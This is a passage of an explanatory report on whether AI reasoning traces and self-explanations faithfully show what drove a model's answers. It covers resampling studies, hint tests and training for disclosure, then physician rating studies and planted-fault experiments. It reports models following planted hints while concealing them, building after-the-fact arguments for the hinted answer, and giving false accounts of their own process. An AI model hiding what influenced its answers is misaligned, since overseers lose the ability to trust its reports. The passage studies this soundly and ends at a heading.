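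Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 50%, the estimate can easily fall anywhere from 36% to 64%. A jump of 42 points is too large to be this kind of noise, but smaller jumps could be noise, and a trace with hundreds of steps gives hundreds of chances for a false alarm. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts across the whole series of estimates, and call a step *consequential* only if it very probably changed the probability by more than 10 points. Such steps are rare, making up about 2% of those written by the smallest model in the study.

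A step can have an advantage of zero and still matter to the answer. If a model always evaluates a logical formula correctly, every step has an advantage of zero, because no step changes the expected chance of a right answer. Leaving out one of the steps might still have led to a wrong answer. Only editing the trace can show whether the answer depends on a step.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a hint test. They gave a small model 100 accounts of real disputes in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, along with a cue suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases the cue had in effect determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the cue might contain no step that affected the answer.

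### Could a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues asked other language models to rate the importance of every step from the text alone. The best model did better than guessing, but it scored only about a ninth of the highest achievable score on one set of mathematics problems and about a sixth on another. The highest achievable score is below 100% because the researchers' own measurements are estimates.

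They then trained critic models for this task. The critics' performance depended on whether the trace ended in a right or a wrong answer. The table covers the 0.5% of steps that each critic rated most important, on problems from the same collections as its training data.

| The trace ended in | Share of these steps that were consequential | Highest achievable |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
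| A correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

On a new set of problems, the critics scored 18–29% for correct answers, where the highest achievable score was 56%. They did well on wrong answers, perhaps partly because the consequential step in those is often the one where the model states its answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the mathematics.

Both the judges and the models that wrote the traces were small by the standards of late 2026, and no people took part, so the study doesn't show how well human experts would do. A mathematician who worked through the geometry problem might notice the sign error and recognise why the check on point A was important. But she still wouldn't know whether the model would have found the error later anyway, and the advantage depends on that. An expert can judge from the text whether a step is correct and whether the argument needs it, but the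 text may not show how much the step changed this model's chances, because that depends on the model itself.

### Traces that are easy to read

Traces also differ in how easily a person can follow them. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. The first was the raw output of DeepSeek-R1. Another model produced the second by summarising this output and the third by writing an explanation based on it. A program assembled the fourth from the relevant facts in the passage.

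The researchers recruited 25 people for each kind of trace, 100 in all, although the paper's introduction gives the total as 125. Participants rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of trace to see which kind improved the models' accuracy most.

| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Value for training |
|---|---|---|---|
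| Raw DeepSeek-R1 output | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | In between |
| Assembled by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Poor |

The traces that were most useful for training models were therefore the hardest for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the traces they use to train models.

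The study also asked participants whether the text helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The program's traces again scored highest, with 4.86, even though no model had produced them while working out an answer. The study's "faithfulness" ratings don't show what drove the answer either, because they concern gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the passage. All these ratings measure what this report calls plausibility. The participants were online recruits, not experts, but expertise in the subject would not have helped them tell where a trace came from.

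Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with 99,528 traces from 12 open models. They measured how long and repetitive the traces were and how often the reasoning changed direction. They also gave weaker models longer and longer portions of each trace and recorded how soon those models could solve the problem.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 82% of the problems but came eleventh out of twelve in helping weaker models. The least accurate, a small Nemotron model, solved 49% and came first. The pattern was less consistent across all twelve, since the second most accurate model, DeepSeek-R1, came third. The comparison may also favour weak models, because Roytburg and colleagues tested only traces that had led to a correct answer. The problems a weak model solves are probably easier on average,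 so the models it helps would find them easier too.

Short traces were often unhelpful, and the most helpful ones tended to be long and repetitive. A brief trace may be pleasant to read but skip steps that a less capable reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues did little testing with people, so it is still unclear whether a trace that helps a weaker model also helps a human.

### Explanations that predict the next answer

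The evidence so far is fairly bleak, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It judges explanations by whether they help an observer predict a model's other answers. For example, suppose a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. An observer then predicts what the model will say about another patient, whose profile differs in one or two respects. If age decided the first case, a faithful explanation should mention age, and the observer should predict more accurately with the explanation than without it.

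The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

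If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The results held when observers got reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

To check whether the explanations helped only because any sensible comment on a case would, the researchers had other models explain the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they draw on some information about the model's decision-making that other models lack.

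But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they describe the process behind that behaviour, since Claude's false account of carrying the one would also let an observer predict its answers to other sums. The observers were themselves language models, which may learn more or less from an explanation than people do.

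### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Training affects how often models disclose the hints they follow. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple hint test on successive versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of its training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it followed 19% of the hints and concealed 43% of those it followed. It often described the conflict openly, writing, for example, that its own calculation gave C but that it would go with the B in the data. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed 15% of the hints and concealed 57% of those it followed. It now tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own reasoning.

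In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to directly train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to disclose what influenced their answers. In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late". If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the inserted word must have made the difference, because nothing else has changed, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

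The model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion or none would have earned the reward only half the time. The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, which is 1 for perfect disclosure and 0 for none.

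For inserted words, the score rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose from nearly zero to 0.66 and 0.61. The paper reports the same two figures for models trained only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. Those models still failed to mention the influence in their explanations.

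The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.18 on suggestions, and Qwen showed no transfer. This is a serious limitation because the influences that matter most in practice are ones nobody has thought to insert. The explanations also became shorter, so they may have become more faithful but less complete.

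Cheah and colleagues point out another weakness. They determined only once, before training, which insertions changed the answer. As training changed the model, its decisions may have drifted towards those old labels, which could account for part of the gain. The model wrote each explanation after its answer, so the study shows that training can improve post-hoc rationales but doesn't test whether the same training would improve traces.

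### Should anyone read traces as reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a co-author of the study of four kinds of trace, thinks people should stop treating these traces as reasoning. His group's position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, was titled "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" Quanta Magazine describes the evidence. In 2025, the group replaced the correct traces in a model's training data with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution. Researchers at New York University had already shown in 2024 that rows of dots could replace readable reasoning.

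Kambhampati compares a model's reasoning trace to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. The words help the model retrieve something useful from what it learned in training, but they don't necessarily describe how it reaches the answer. The model produces sentences that look like reasoning because its training data contained so many of them.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and he attributed an earlier, much-discussed failure of reasoning models to a training quirk that newer models no longer have. As evidence, he cited the published reasoning behind OpenAI's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check its mathematics, but they can't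 use it to judge whether the original trace was faithful.

The argument from necessity, which Emmons and colleagues made and Dhoot and colleagues tested, is a better reply to Kambhampati. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next word. If a task needs more, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and its own text is the obvious place. The editing experiments support this, since cutting a trace short did the most damage on hard questions. Measurements by Du and colleagues support it too. They found at least one consequential step in nearly all traces for the hardest competition problems, and in a smaller share of traces for easy ones.

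The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The dots show that a trace can be useful without meaning anything to a reader, so even if a model needs its trace, the words may not mean what they seem to. Dhoot and colleagues accept this, and limit their conclusion to models that don't hide information in innocent-looking text. But an experiment in which a model learned to work with meaningless traces doesn't show that ordinary traces are meaningless. When a model writes "26", then "remainder 2" and then "C", and can't get to C without those steps, the simplest explanation is that it used them.

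Kambhampati's warning is therefore most convincing for questions that a model could answer without writing anything, and the case for reading traces is strongest when the task is too hard for that. This boundary differs between models, so someone has to measure it for each one. Many decisions that people want explained are probably easy enough for a model to make without written reasoning. For example, a model can accept or refuse a loan application in a single word, so its trace need not include its real reasons.

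## Physicians score a model's clinical reasoning

A physician can at least tell whether the medicine in a model's reasoning is sound. In an *expert rating study*, people trained in a field score explanations or reasoning traces against stated criteria. A widely reported example is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). It tested two OpenAI models from late 2024, o1-preview and o1, on six kinds of clinical task. Physicians gave o1-preview full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, had earned full marks in 28 of 80.

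### Ten points for a clinical note

The scale behind these marks is called R-IDEA. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, introduced it in 2021 to give doctors in training feedback on the notes they write when they admit a patient to hospital. A rater awards up to ten points:

| Part of the note | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
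| Summary of the case | 0–4 | One point each for the main risk factors, the chief complaint, its course over time, and medical terms that sum up the problem |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses) | 0–2 | An explicit list with explicit priorities |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | At least two objective findings |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | At least two objective findings for at least one alternative |

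Four physicians refined the scale on 90 notes, discussing their disagreements after each round. They then scored 252 notes by 30 trainees at a New York medical centre. Three of the physicians rated the same 50 notes and agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The notes averaged 5.75 points, and 53% scored at least 6, the panel's threshold for high quality.

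Raters probably agree so well because they mostly check whether the text includes certain things. Agreement can be much lower when the criteria are looser. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a study of reasoning models in physiotherapy for low-back pain, the corresponding figure was 0.12.

R-IDEA measures whether written reasoning meets the standard of a good clinical note. Schaye and colleagues' panel scored whether a note demonstrated reasoning, but not whether the reasoning was accurate, because it did not have the patients' full records. Schaye and colleagues expected supervising doctors to judge both in practice, and did not test whether the scores match any other measure of a trainee's ability.

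### What the physicians rated

To assess written reasoning, Brodeur and colleagues used 20 simulated patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme. Each case has four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, giving 80 responses in total. Two internists scored the responses, and a third settled any disagreements. The scores for human doctors came from an earlier study in which 21 attending physicians and 18 residents (doctors in specialist training) each worked through one case, according to BIDMC's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024).

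Another experiment used 143 difficult cases from the same journal. Two physicians scored each list of diagnoses from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the true diagnosis. They gave the same score in 120 cases (84%), and their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.66.

The table shows the main results of the experiments that physicians graded. A sixth experiment compared probability estimates with reference values and needed no raters.

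| Task | Cases | Model | Physicians | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 143 | 78% | Compared on a subset only | 0.66 |
| Full marks on R-IDEA | 20 | 78 of 80 responses | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | 0.89 |
| Managing a patient's care (median score) | 5 | 89% | 34% | 0.71 |
| Older diagnostic cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% | 0.42 |
| Emergency patients, exact or very close diagnosis at triage | 76 | 67% | 55% and 50% | 0.51 |

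The gap on the older diagnostic cases was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only six cases.

The emergency experiment has the strongest design, because it used real, randomly selected patients, and two attending physicians diagnosed them from the same records as the models. Two other physicians then graded the answers without knowing their source. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers hid the source by using software to reduce every answer to a ranked list of at most five disease names and spell out the abbreviations.

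The blinding worked for most lists but not all. Brodeur and colleagues call it successful because one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But the first grader also identified the source correctly for 15.2%. If the 83.6% and 15.2% are both shares of all the lists, as seems likely, this grader guessed wrong on only about 1% of them, and so was nearly always right when guessing.

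It also removed the reasoning, leaving only a list of disease names, so the blinded experiment compares only diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues describe no blinding for the experiment on written reasoning, and its raters scored only the model's responses. In the 2024 study, the graders did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each answer, according to Mass General Brigham's *Head-to-Head Comparisons of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Internal Medicine Physicians*.

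### What ten out of ten leaves open

Suppose a model assesses the pregnant patient whose case Anthropic gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It writes that a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, has new high blood pressure and has had acute upper abdominal pain since this morning. It ranks pre-eclampsia first, citing her blood pressure of 162/98 and the stage of her pregnancy, and gallbladder disease second, citing her raised liver enzymes and the site of the pain. This note would probably earn all ten points.

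The model may have diagnosed pre-eclampsia by weighing these findings, by following a colleague's opinion in the prompt, or by recognising a similar case from its training data. The note and its score could be identical in all three situations, so a note can get a full score without faithfully describing how the model reached the diagnosis.

Claude's real explanation did not mention gallbladder disease, so it would have lost the points for alternatives. The lost points would have reflected a real omission, but only by chance, because a sentence about gallbladder disease earns the points whether or not the disease played any part in the model's computation.

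Brodeur and colleagues' raters also scored only o1-preview's finished answer, which is a post-hoc rationale, and did not see its private reasoning trace. The prompt had asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which nearly match the headings of the R-IDEA scale. Brodeur and colleagues don't claim to have tested faithfulness, and they accurately describe R-IDEA as a scale for *documenting* clinical reasoning.

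Nor do full marks guarantee that the medicine is right. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives both kinds of result for the 2024 study, which tested the older model GPT-4:

| Who wrote the response | Median R-IDEA score | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest scores and by far the fewest errors. GPT-4 and the attending physicians differed by only about one response, so the comparison with the residents is more informative. The residents may have made fewer errors partly because someone who writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. Daniel Restrepo, a co-author of both the 2024 study and the *Science* paper, told Mass General Brigham that the metric "rewarded verbosity" and that GPT-4 wrote more. He said experts in clinical reasoning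 tend to mention fewer but more telling features.

The trainees' notes in Schaye and colleagues' study fit this account. They averaged 3.37 of 4 points for the summary but only 0.49 of 2 for explaining alternatives, apparently because the trainees spent little time on that part. A doctor may have considered an alternative without writing it down, while a language model can add a paragraph about one in seconds.

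### When nearly every response gets full marks

A scale can't separate good responses from better ones when almost all of them get the top score. If a newer model got a ten on all 80 responses, R-IDEA couldn't show whether its reasoning was better than o1-preview's. The agreement between the raters is also less informative, because they agreed on 79 of 80 responses mostly by giving nearly everything a ten. The kappa of 0.89 depends on the few responses that scored lower.

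Another measure on the same cases gave a much less dramatic result. Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each response included at the first stage, which matters more to a patient than a well-organised note. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. With at most 18 responses in each group, this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

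Harder cases lower the scores a little. Studies of language models increasingly use R-IDEA to look beyond accuracy, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. In one such study, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. The models had to request test results one at a time before deciding. Seventeen models provided full reasoning traces, which a language model scored on an adapted version of R-IDEA. The researchers had checked this judge against one experienced haematologist.

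The traces averaged 8.22 points, and 91% reached the threshold of 6. Yet the study's most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an overall accuracy of only 68%. The threshold is also a poor standard for models, because Schaye and colleagues based it partly on how many trainees they were willing to fail.

Models with higher-scoring traces did tend to be more accurate, however. The paper's abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy", but its results show a correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models. GPT-OSS 120B was one exception, with 8.90 points for reasoning but 56% accuracy. Many failures began when models did not request information they needed. In the last round they obtained only about a quarter of the available information, often omitting the molecular tests needed to choose a treatment. A model can reason well from the results it has and still choose the wrong treatment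 because it never requested the decisive one.

### Does the management rubric reward long lists?

The most quoted result of the *Science* study uses a different scale. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, an online letter to *Science*, allenlimd objects that the scoring rubric mainly rewards long lists.

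Most questions on the rubric are scored like a checklist. Each item adds a fixed number of points, and there is no penalty for unnecessary or wrong tests. A question about unexplained weight loss has 22 items worth 19 points in total, and a scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns the same single point as screening for food insecurity. A doctor who chooses a few tests carefully can't score as high as a model that names everything. The letter mentions one exception, a question about antibiotics on which clinically wrong choices earn no points.

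The same problem affects the experiment on choosing diagnostic tests, which used a separate scale from 0 to 2. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders gave the plan a 1, for "helpful". In a hospital, such a plan would be expensive and expose the patient to needless procedures.

The criticism of what the rubric measures is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from long lists. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, and it scored only 42% on the same cases. In the emergency experiment, nobody could list more than five diagnoses, and o1 still did better than both physicians at triage, with 51 of 76 patients against 42 and 38. By admission, when more information was available, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Rescoring the management answers with a deduction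 for needless tests would show how much of the gap in management scores remains.

The letter also points out that five of the six experiments compare the models with physicians from earlier studies. On the management cases, those physicians had answered the same questions, but different graders had scored their answers. If the earlier graders were stricter, that would explain part of the gap between the models' scores and the physicians'.

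The authors do not seem to have published a reply to the letter. They acknowledge in the paper that cases written for teaching may overstate how well models do with messy real records. In June 2026 Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, discussed the study with Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the study validated the models' diagnostic performance, and that deploying a model would not by itself improve patient care. The published interview does not address the rubric.

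### Reasons for a decision that doctors had already made

The model in the *Science* study explained diagnoses it had made itself. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), Liu, Long and colleagues instead gave a model the patient's data and the treatment that doctors had chosen, and had it write reasoning that connected the two. They wanted to know whether such texts could serve as training data for medical AI, since records usually contain a doctor's decision without the reasons for it.

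The cases were 200 patients of a fertility clinic in Chengdu, China, and the model was DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues compared three prompts:

- instructions only
- instructions plus five randomly chosen examples with brief expert reasoning, all of them ordinary or short-protocol in vitro fertilisation (IVF)
- instructions plus six examples with detailed reasoning, which physicians had chosen to cover the main types of treatment

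Two reproductive specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, both scored all 600 texts from 1 to 5. They did not know which prompt had produced each text, and they received the texts in different random orders. GPT-4o scored the texts by the same three criteria.

| Prompt | Logic and clarity: experts / GPT-4o | Use of key information: experts / GPT-4o | Clinical accuracy: experts / GPT-4o |
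|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4.18 / 4.00 | 4.30 / 3.98 | 3.85 / 3.96 |
| Random examples | 4.31 / 4.00 | 4.42 / 4.00 | 3.91 / 3.98 |
| Chosen examples | 4.56 / 4.00 | 4.66 / 4.00 | 4.18 / 3.98 |

The experts clearly preferred the texts written with the chosen examples. According to the paper's abstract, random examples were no better than none, but the results show small gains in clarity and use of information, though not in accuracy. There were more chosen examples than random ones, and they were also more detailed and varied, so Liu and colleagues can't tell which of these differences helped.

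GPT-4o gave almost every text a 4, so its scores didn't reflect the differences that the experts saw. Anyone who checked only for consistency would have thought it an excellent grader. This result is a reason for caution, but it comes from one older model with one set of instructions and doesn't prove that AI evaluators can't do the job.

In one case, the experts caught a mistake that most patients would have no way to notice. Both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene, and the doctors had recommended genetic testing of the embryos. With the two weaker prompts, the model wrote that conventional IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal. But the test requires doctors to inject the sperm directly into the egg, because stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the sample.

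The experts' scores have limits too. Liu and colleagues report that the two specialists' scores were within a point of each other at least 88% of the time. That is a loose standard of agreement when the best and worst prompts differ by only about a third of a point. Averages over 200 cases can still reveal a difference that small, but a single text's score is much less informative.

None of these texts could be a faithful account of how the doctors reached their decisions. The doctors had made those decisions between 2020 and 2022, and the model was given only their records and decisions. The experts still gave most of the texts high marks, which is reasonable because none of the three criteria covered how the decisions were made. A hospital that showed patients such a text as "the reason for your treatment" would be giving them a plausible reconstruction of the doctors' reasoning, even if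 every sentence was medically correct.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Experts can also find errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. In September 2026, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* on 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This count includes any false claim, even one in an approach that the model later abandoned, so an error did not have to affect the argument to count.

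Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models independently reviewed all of them. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He decided 16 of the 24 cases this way, so the rate depends considerably on one person's judgement.

Medical studies have found higher rates, though with different models and definitions. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model was right in 95% of cases, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. If both figures cover the same cases, the model reached a correct diagnosis with a faulty trace in at least 63% of them. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), physicians labelled 305 segments of model-written clinical reasoning. They judged 52% correct and 24% incorrect,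 and were uncertain about 23%, which suggests that even physicians often find it hard to tell from the text whether reasoning is sound.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (October 2026) reports the most recent figures. It tested four fairly small open models on the Spanish examination for specialist medical training and examined their reasons for rejecting the options they did not choose. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of correct answers included a wrong reason for rejecting another option. Confidence scores were no lower for these answers than for correct answers with sound reasons, so a user could not have used the scores to identify them.

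Researchers can find bad reasoning behind correct answers only if they check those answers too. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) classified errors only where the final answer was wrong, so their results can't show how often the models were right for bad reasons.

A wrong reason can still be faithful, since a model may really have rejected an option because of a false belief about a drug. Claude's account of carrying the one described a correct method that it hadn't used, so raters looking for errors would have passed it. Even for false beliefs, these studies count only the errors that raters noticed. Finding out how many they missed requires knowing in advance where the errors are.

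## Experiments with planted faults: whether explanations help readers catch errors

In a *planted-fault test*, researchers insert a known error or bias, show an explanation to some readers but not others, and compare what the readers do. Because the researchers know where the faults are, they can measure a detection rate (the share of faults that readers notice) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases that readers flag). They need both rates because a reader who flags every case catches every fault. In many experiments, they also record the readers' final decisions, since a doctor may doubt a system and still follow it.

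Researchers can plant the fault in the model or in the explanation. They can build a biased model and explain it faithfully, which tests whether the explanation lets readers see the bias. Or they can change a number in a sound reasoning trace to test whether readers check what they read. The edited trace no longer records what the model did, so a reader can catch the error without learning what drove the model's answer.

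### Clinicians and a model that judged by age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) planted the fault in the model and tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the survey ran in 13 states from April 2022 to January 2023, so it predates the use of today's language models in medicine.

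The clinicians also saw a model's ratings for the three diseases. The researchers randomly chose 226 of them to also see a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the ratings. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

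Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, reports that a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heat maps did not make up for the loss. On these figures, advice without heat maps lowers overall accuracy if the model is biased in more than about a fifth of cases.

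The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. For the model that judged by age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A heat map shows which part of the image mattered, but not which property of that part. The doctors in the pneumonia project of the 1990s had an easier task, because their model's rule about asthma was a sentence they could disagree with. A sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia in anyone over 80" might have helped Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, but the experiment didn't include one.

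### Better decisions without better judgement

Other experiments with clinicians have had more encouraging results, but they didn't plant faults. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The three conditions also came one after another, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

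In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy. But all the advice in the study was correct, as its authors acknowledge, so a participant who agreed with all of it would have done very well.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, an explanation changes accuracy as follows:

*change in accuracy = (additional right advice that people accept) − (additional wrong advice that people accept)*

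Suppose a doctor and a system disagree in 18 out of 100 cases, and the system is right in 12 of them. An explanation leads the doctor to accept the system's answer in an additional third of these disagreements, regardless of who is right. The doctor gains four correct diagnoses and loses two, so accuracy rises by two points. Judged by average accuracy, the explanation helped, although the doctor has become no better at telling good advice from bad. If all the advice in a study is right, the losses can't appear. Researchers therefore have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did for sound and biased models.

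### Six layouts for the same reasoning

The layout of a language model's reasoning might affect how easily people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes and gave them school arithmetic problems, logic problems, or factual questions that require combining several facts.

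GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning. The researchers tried 140 problems and kept 27 that it had answered correctly in all six layouts. They then inserted errors into the reasoning for nine of these problems, producing 42 faulty traces. Each contained exactly one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and they checked each by hand.

Participants saw one such problem in all six layouts, some with the error and some without. For each trace, they chose the step they thought contained the error, said there was none or said they couldn't tell. They also worked through two other problems, one on the structure of the reasoning and one on trust, and finally named their favourite layout.

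| Layout | Overall favourite of | False alarms on correct traces | Errors located | Agreement on the key step (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 0.30 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0.37 |
| A plan, then its execution (plan-and-solve) | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 0.26 |
| A series of smaller problems (least-to-most) | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 0.19 |
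| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 0.11 |

Readers located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain step-by-step reasoning, but plan-and-solve was the most popular. If one trace in ten contained an error, readers of 100 plain traces would locate nine or ten of the ten errors and raise about seven false alarms, so more than half of their objections would be justified. With 100 plan-and-solve traces, they would locate about six errors and raise about 17 false alarms, so only about a quarter of their objections would be justified.

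The last column shows how much participants agreed on a separate question, which step led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. This is more surprising because the traces averaged fewer than four steps. Participants agreed least about the template, even though that layout is meant to make the structure explicit. They were judging from the text, whereas Du and colleagues needed repeated resampling to find out which steps changed a model's chances.

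### How much the comparison can support

Each participant judged each layout only once in the error task, so each layout received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty traces. The false-alarm rates for plan-and-solve and plain reasoning are consistent with 5 out of 26 and 2 out of 26, and a gap of three judgements is too small to establish a difference. The gap in locating errors is more convincing because the percentages are consistent with 12 out of 21 and 21 out of 22, which would be unlikely if the two layouts were equally good.

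The preference for plan-and-solve is also slight, since 26% and 22% of 50 people differ by only two votes, 13 to 11. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured layouts that serve them less well, and they cite least-to-most, which participants most often chose as the best layout for locating errors. But participants located 90.5% of the errors in that layout, the second-best result. They were wrong about it only in that they also raised more false alarms, and that difference again depends on a few judgements.

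The design may have made the errors easier to find than they would be in practice. Someone who sees the same problem six times, sometimes with the error and sometimes without, can compare the versions. The problems were also easy enough for GPT-5 to solve in every layout. An inserted error may also stand out from the surrounding text more than a model's own mistake would, because a whole trace can be consistent with a wrong interpretation of the problem.

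Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that each layout came from its own prompt, so the traces differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure. Participants had to be adults who were comfortable reading English, but they didn't need to know the subject matter. A physician reading a clinical trace can check it against medical knowledge, and so might depend less on the layout or miss different errors.

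### A trace rewritten for its readers

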